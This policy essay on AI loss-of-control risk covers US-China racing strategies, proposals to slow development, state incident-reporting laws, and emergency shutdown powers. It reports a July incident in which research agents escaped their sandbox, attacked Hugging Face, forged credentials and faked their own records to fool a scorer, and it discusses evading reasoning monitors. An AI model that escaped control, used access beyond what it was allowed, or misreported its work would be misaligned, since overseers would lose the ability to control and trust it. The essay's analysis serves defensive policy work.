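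Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage works, whereas Mazarr wants governments to hide, disperse and defend them so that nobody is tempted to attack. He also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to interfere with each other's AI programmes, while each gathers better intelligence, keeps up in AI and prepares its society for accidents and attacks.

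Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others. Neither side would then gain total dominance all at once, so its rival would have no reason to strike before it was too late. He expected a series of separate dangers, including incidents in which AI systems spontaneously cause harm, possibly starting within months. The July attack was such an incident, but it is little evidence of how gradual further progress will be.

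RAND's "Rideout" strategy of April 2026 also relies on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and by developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or limit its pace. They drew on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can ride out a nuclear attack and still respond is under less pressure to strike first.

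In the racing game, a successful Rideout strategy would reduce the disadvantage of coming second. Suppose both states prepare so well that a lone racer gets only 7 and its rival gets 3. Racing then adds 2 instead of 5, and the threshold falls from 5 to 2 percent. But if the same preparations also halved the harm from a disaster, from 100 to 50, the threshold would rise to 4 percent, because states would have less to fear from racing. So resilience can weaken one reason for restraint while making everyone safer.

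### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for less in an essay earlier that year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed requiring outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and letting the government block any model that failed. He compared this to the rules for aircraft and thought stricter measures might be needed later.

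By 12 September he thought the industry should slow down. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models became critically capable. His plan, as Financial Express (2026) summarises it, has three parts:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. The evaluators can publish what they find, apart from certain legally protected or sensitive information.
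2. Companies in democracies agree on safety checkpoints. For example, a model able to escape common security measures would have to pass tests showing that it was unlikely to do so.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments agree on limits, with strong verification.

Anthropic committed to the first part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and also promised to admit evaluators. Neither promise requires a slower pace, but evaluators inside several companies could later check whether they were all keeping to one.

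Rival companies face much the same dilemma as rival states. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", because if one stops, less conscientious people will take its place. The companies could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law restricts agreements between competitors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, Amodei suggested that the government might grant waivers to let companies set safety standards together.

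On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regard public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement between competitors. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to wait for official permission before they coordinate, although Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

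#### Would rivals catch up?

The main objection to slowing down AI development is that China would catch up. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, then slows down enough to reach a certain level of AI a year late. If China keeps its pace, it will reach that level four months before the United States.

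Amodei takes this objection seriously. He wants to keep the American lead as large as possible by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, cracking down on smuggling and unauthorised use of overseas data centres, and better protecting American models from theft and copying. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would also slow them down.

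His timetable is a weakness because he expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years, but he warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A slowdown early enough to prevent that would have to rely on the present lead or on China's agreement. China may also be less willing to agree while the United States is trying to cut off its chip supply.

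Amodei describes four levels of international agreement, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban particular uses of AI, such as help with biological weapons. They could require safety tests before a model's release, limit how fast AI improves itself, or limit the overall pace of development. He thinks a limit on the overall pace is unlikely soon, because a country that cheated could gain a large military advantage. He finds a limit on self-improvement more promising, because slowing it from extremely fast to moderately fast might make AI much safer without either side giving up too much.

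Hendrycks and colleagues objected in 2025 that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify the halt. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce an agreement. This threat could help when inspectors had clearly established a violation, but it would bring back all the problems of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) whenever the evidence was disputed.

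Verification is hard because civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would see commercial and military secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies that joined could gain access to valuable government markets. The cartel might reduce fears of a surprise attack, but it would do less to address loss of control, since a civilian research model can escape too, as OpenAI's did.

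### What Beijing and Washington have said to each other

China has officially recognised loss of control as a risk. In September 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the danger of AI systems acquiring outside resources, copying themselves and trying to seize control from people. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that President Xi Jinping has more recently mentioned "loss of control" in a speech, but adds that it is hard for an outsider to know what to make of this. These statements do not show how likely Beijing thinks the risk is, and policy in the racing game depends on that estimate.

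Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe the AI race as a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Chinese experts did not expect their country to suddenly fall decisively behind. If that is still true, China has less reason to race recklessly or sabotage American projects than the theory behind MAIM suggests. It might change its mind if an American company came close to automating AI research, or if Washington announced that it was seeking a decisive lead.

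The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a useful but narrow precedent, because it does not cover an AI system that escapes from a laboratory or attacks another country's networks. In September 2026, Amodei still described a wider agreement with China as something to work towards.

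The RAND paper *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (Chase and Marcellino, 2025) recommends starting with expert working groups, small confidence-building measures and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials meet outside experts informally. Such contacts could eventually provide the back channel that players in RAND's crisis exercise wanted. They would be particularly useful if one country's AI accidentally attacked the other country, because the victim would need a quick and believable explanation.

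Talks could also change what each government believes about the risk, but a warning from a rival is hard to trust. In the racing game, each state is better off if the other holds back, so each has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A Chinese official who hears Americans call for a slowdown while they tighten chip controls may suspect a trick, and an American official may suspect the same of a Chinese proposal. Evidence the other side can check for itself, such as records of a real incident or an experiment its own scientists can repeat, would be more persuasive than a government's assurances.

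## What preparations exist, and what is missing?

Most preparations now in force concern the companies that build advanced AI. California already requires them to publish safety plans and report the worst incidents, New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027, and some companies have tightened their own controls since the summer of 2026. If an AI system escaped, someone outside the company might have to cut it off or keep a hospital running without its usual software, and it is much less clear who would do this.

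### Prevention

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model at that level could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to Fortune (2026).

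The July agents had reached the internet through one shared service. OpenAI is now isolating its sandboxes more thoroughly, so that breaking into one such service should not be enough for an agent to get out. It also uses its own models to attack these barriers continuously and look for weak points.

OpenAI is also changing its training to address the habits it blamed for the attack. It is making more use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken or impossible task and asking for help or stopping. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed passwords. This kind of training may work only in situations similar to the exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, learned to avoid blackmail in tests but still misbehaved in less familiar situations.

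The law leaves most such choices to the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight, which is roughly what happened in July. But the company writes its own framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

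Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned voluntary commitments to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to a Future of Life Institute review cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. California and New York have no equivalent, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. However, the audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so a company that followed a weak framework might pass, although the auditor must also assess its internal controls.

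The European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate, as Stix and colleagues note. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. In September 2026, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

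Organisations that use AI can also reduce the danger, even if they know nothing about a model's goals. Stix and colleagues suggest that they examine where they are deploying a system, what its tools would let it do, and what it has permission to do. A utility that wanted an AI agent to manage its grid would first ask whether a failure could spread to other systems, and then whether the agent needed a connection to the circuit breakers. If it did, the utility might let the agent open one breaker at a time and require an engineer's approval to open more than one. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might talk poorly informed users into granting wider permissions, so the engineer who works with the agent every day should probably not be the only person who can extend its permissions.

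They think such limits would be necessary even if developers learned to give AI systems exactly the right goals, because a system with the right goals can still malfunction. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to produce a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access for one fault to cause a loss of control. Society would then have to prevent such faults indefinitely, or contain each one that occurs, using testing, monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

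### Detection

For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. For models in Astra's class, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators permanent access, which would give outsiders more chances to find such gaps. These promises are voluntary.

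Governments depend largely on companies to tell them when something has gone wrong. The text of New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
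|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
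| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An AI acting on its own does not count as a reportable incident under any of these laws unless something else is also true. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. It must be one of the following:

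- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that an incident such as an unsupervised AI cyberattack, or a model evading control, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
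- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

If nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, only the clause on deception can apply. A deputy director of California's emergency office told a state hearing on 10 August that the office had concluded the July attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. According to KQED, this is because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking.

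Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents had arguably used deception, but that a material increase in catastrophic risk would be harder to show. Evidence published after the hearing strengthens the case for deception. METR found that some agents had faked entries in their own records, although they were trying to fool a scorer, which may not count as a control or a monitor. OpenAI's own timeline gives a better example, from 13 July, when agents obtained a signing key and forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services. A lawyer could reasonably call that deception to subvert a control, but would still have to prove the material increase in catastrophic risk.

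New York's original 2025 text, as published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It listed certain autonomous behaviour by a model as a safety incident if the behaviour gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final law repealed that text and adopted California's definition.

Large developers must also send the state of California summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could warn the state before an incident. But Arnold and Llerena point out that companies have a reason to assess less if a law requires them to share their assessments without setting minimum standards for those assessments.

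Incident reports are confidential, so the public may never learn of an incident. New York and Illinois can share reports with other parts of government, and will publish anonymised summaries from 2028 and 2029 respectively. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can tell how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are surprising, demonstrate advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure, even if no one was harmed. A company could send a short notice at first and a full account after dealing with the problem, which would keep the burden low. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and write detailed rules. New York's new office will be able to write rules, though it may not be able to widen a definition that the legislature has fixed. OpenAI has asked California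 to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Governments would also have to share warnings across borders. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement, and Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States pay for such a system. They also suggest that American officials use the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. China has officially recognized loss of control as a risk, which gives Beijing and Washington a common subject for a warning channel, but they would still have to set one up.

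### Containment

OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false. In June, on-call staff had advised that a test could continue after an alert, so the new rule makes pausing the default. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Eventually it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

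California nearly required AI developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, left both requirements out of his later bill, SB 53. He told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. A kill switch at OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but the company was already able to stop them and did not do so earlier because it had not understood what they were doing.

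A data centre's owner may have a harder choice, because many customers share the same building. Jackson explains that one customer's misbehaving AI is difficult to pick out from everyone else's activity, and that switching off the whole centre could stop unrelated critical services. He recommends that operators learn to trace and isolate a single customer's system. Customers could help by telling each other when their own programs behave strangely, since a rogue system might disturb others that share its computing power.

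Public officials may not know whether they are allowed to act in an AI incident. Firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson expects the situation to be much more complicated if officials want to disconnect a building because they suspect an AI inside it is disrupting the local water supply. Even if they have the authority, they may not work out what to disconnect before the damage spreads. He wants state and local governments to settle both questions with data-centre operators in advance, and to include AI incidents in their emergency exercises.

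The definition of an emergency is also unsettled. RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies, quoted by Stix and colleagues, describes one as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition suits emergency planners better than the one in the state laws because it would let them respond before anyone had died. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers an AI that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by people. That is reasonable for the research programme the bill proposes, but it would be a poor trigger for a shutdown because a coding tool that edited the wrong file would qualify.

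### Recovery

Jackson mainly argues that some AI accidents will happen whatever people do to prevent them. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied technologies such as nuclear power. In a complex system, two small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly connected, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. AI agents make many existing systems more complex and act faster than people can follow, so Jackson thinks governments should plan for accidents to happen regularly.

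He proposes work at every level:

- Households could keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach.
- Companies could limit how many actions an agent may take in an hour, so that a mistake produces a few wrong orders instead of thousands.
- Power and water companies could keep manual controls and older communication systems that work without AI.
- Emergency services could prepare to coordinate a response if an AI has disrupted their own communications.
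- National governments could support insurance for very large losses, which private insurers may refuse to cover, as many people feared after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Most of these measures work regardless of who or what caused the damage. Players in RAND's crisis exercise had to choose between incompatible responses before they knew who had attacked, but a water company can switch to manual controls without knowing the cause.

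Jackson adds that resilience could be a competitive advantage. Suppose one country gains $1 trillion a year from AI but loses $400 billion to accidents, while a slower rival gains $800 billion and loses $100 billion. The slower country ends up $100 billion a year ahead. This gives governments a reason to spend on resilience even if they care mainly about winning the AI race.

The plan's weakness is that each organisation has an incentive to leave the expense to others. A company that keeps staff trained in manual operation pays for them every year, but it can still be harmed if a careless supplier lets a threat into a shared network. Jackson suggests that companies coordinate or that governments take the lead. Existing bodies could help, such as the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers through which American industries exchange security warnings. Jackson deliberately leaves out the most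 extreme scenarios, so his plan does not show how a society would recover from an AI that was trying to stop the recovery.

Recovery also includes finding out what went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers lead or review an investigation of every serious incident. They would interview staff, read complete transcripts, run the models again in similar situations and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but basic facts could come out sooner.

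METR's investigation of the July attack fell well short of this because OpenAI chose which questions METR could study. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success, according to Mission Local.

### A second July

Suppose that next year a stronger system escapes from a test at an American AI company and breaks into a hospital group's network. The company's monitors should notice first. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the July breach. If a new system acted ten times as fast, a 24-hour warning would shrink to 2.4 hours, still enough time for the 30-minute rule to work. At 50 times the speed, the warning would be just under 29 minutes, and the break-in could happen while staff were still checking the alert. A system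 that learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning might give no warning.

If the company noticed nothing, the victim would have to discover the intrusion. Hugging Face employs skilled engineers and caught the July agents within days. A hospital group might take longer, and its staff would probably assume the intruder was a criminal.

Government would probably be the last to know. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to that month's attack, and it announced this the next day. If OpenAI had been required to report the attack, with the clock starting on 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, so neither would have led to an earlier warning. A rule that covered containment failures could have led to a much earlier one. One of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. If it had reported this within 72 hours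 of 26 May, officials would have known six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI's managers did not understand what such signs meant, and a state office with fewer specialists might not have either.

Who could stop the system would depend on where it was running.

| Where the system is running | Who could stop it | On what authority |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own computers | The developer's staff | The company owns them |
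| A rented part of a data centre | The data-centre operator | Its contract with the customer, if it can find the right one |
| The hospital group's computers | The hospital group | It owns them |
| A private data centre whose owner refuses to act | Perhaps a court or an emergency official | Unclear |
| Hijacked computers in several countries | Each owner or government separately | Different laws in each country |

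The last two problems did not arise in the July attack, because OpenAI controlled the computers running its agents and wanted to stop them. A stronger system might copy its weights elsewhere, or the company might insist that its model was harmless.

The state agencies that receive incident reports would be of limited help in an emergency. They must review the reports, and some can pass the information on, but the reporting rules do not let them halt a model. From January 2027, Illinois will forbid large developers to operate an advanced model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but this rule would not stop a company that had filed one from operating its model during an emergency. Penalties come afterwards and are small. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

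Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead whenever national security is at stake, because states often lack the expertise and resources. That seems right for a crisis that lasts weeks. In the first hours, however, an engineer on call at the company would most likely have to decide whether to stop an expensive project, perhaps on the basis of one alert.

### The dangers of an off switch

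Giving officials the power to shut down AI systems would fill the gap in authority, but emergency powers and kill switches carry their own dangers, including false alarms. Suppose that one test run in 10,000 involves a real escape, and that a monitor catches 99 percent of escapes but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless runs. The monitor would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. A company can pause ten harmless tests without much disruption, but disconnecting ten data centres by mistake could do more damage than the attack it was meant to prevent.

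Intruders can also target a shutdown switch. If ten people can each trigger a shutdown, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of having their credentials stolen, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10 percent a year. Requiring two of the ten to agree cuts the yearly chance that an intruder can trigger a shutdown to about 0.4 percent, if the thefts are independent. But a second approval takes time, which gives a fast-moving AI system longer to act. Automatic shutdown avoids the delay, but nobody can catch a mistake before it takes effect.

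Governments could also abuse such powers. An official might shut down a company that had criticised the government, or cut off communications during a protest, and claim that secret evidence pointed to a rogue AI. Outsiders would find it hard to disprove the claim, since even the experts who spent six days at OpenAI's offices could not answer every question about the July attack. A short time limit, prompt review by a judge and a public explanation afterwards would make abuse harder, and none of them has to delay the first few hours of a shutdown.

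Emergency powers could make detection worse, because a company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to look closely at odd behaviour in its models. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous or combined form, so that they do not suffer for finding problems early. A government could also keep the office that collects early warnings separate from the one that can order a shutdown.

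Newsom raised a different worry when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". An off switch at a large AI company could do the same, because it would have no effect on an open-weight model that someone had downloaded and was running at home.

Broader powers to isolate or shut down computer systems are more dangerous. An order to isolate one customer's programs for 24 hours would do little harm if it were mistaken, and the customer could appeal the next day. An order to shut down a region's data centres or its internet connections could cost lives. The narrow order is therefore much easier to justify, but it would work only against a system that had not yet spread.
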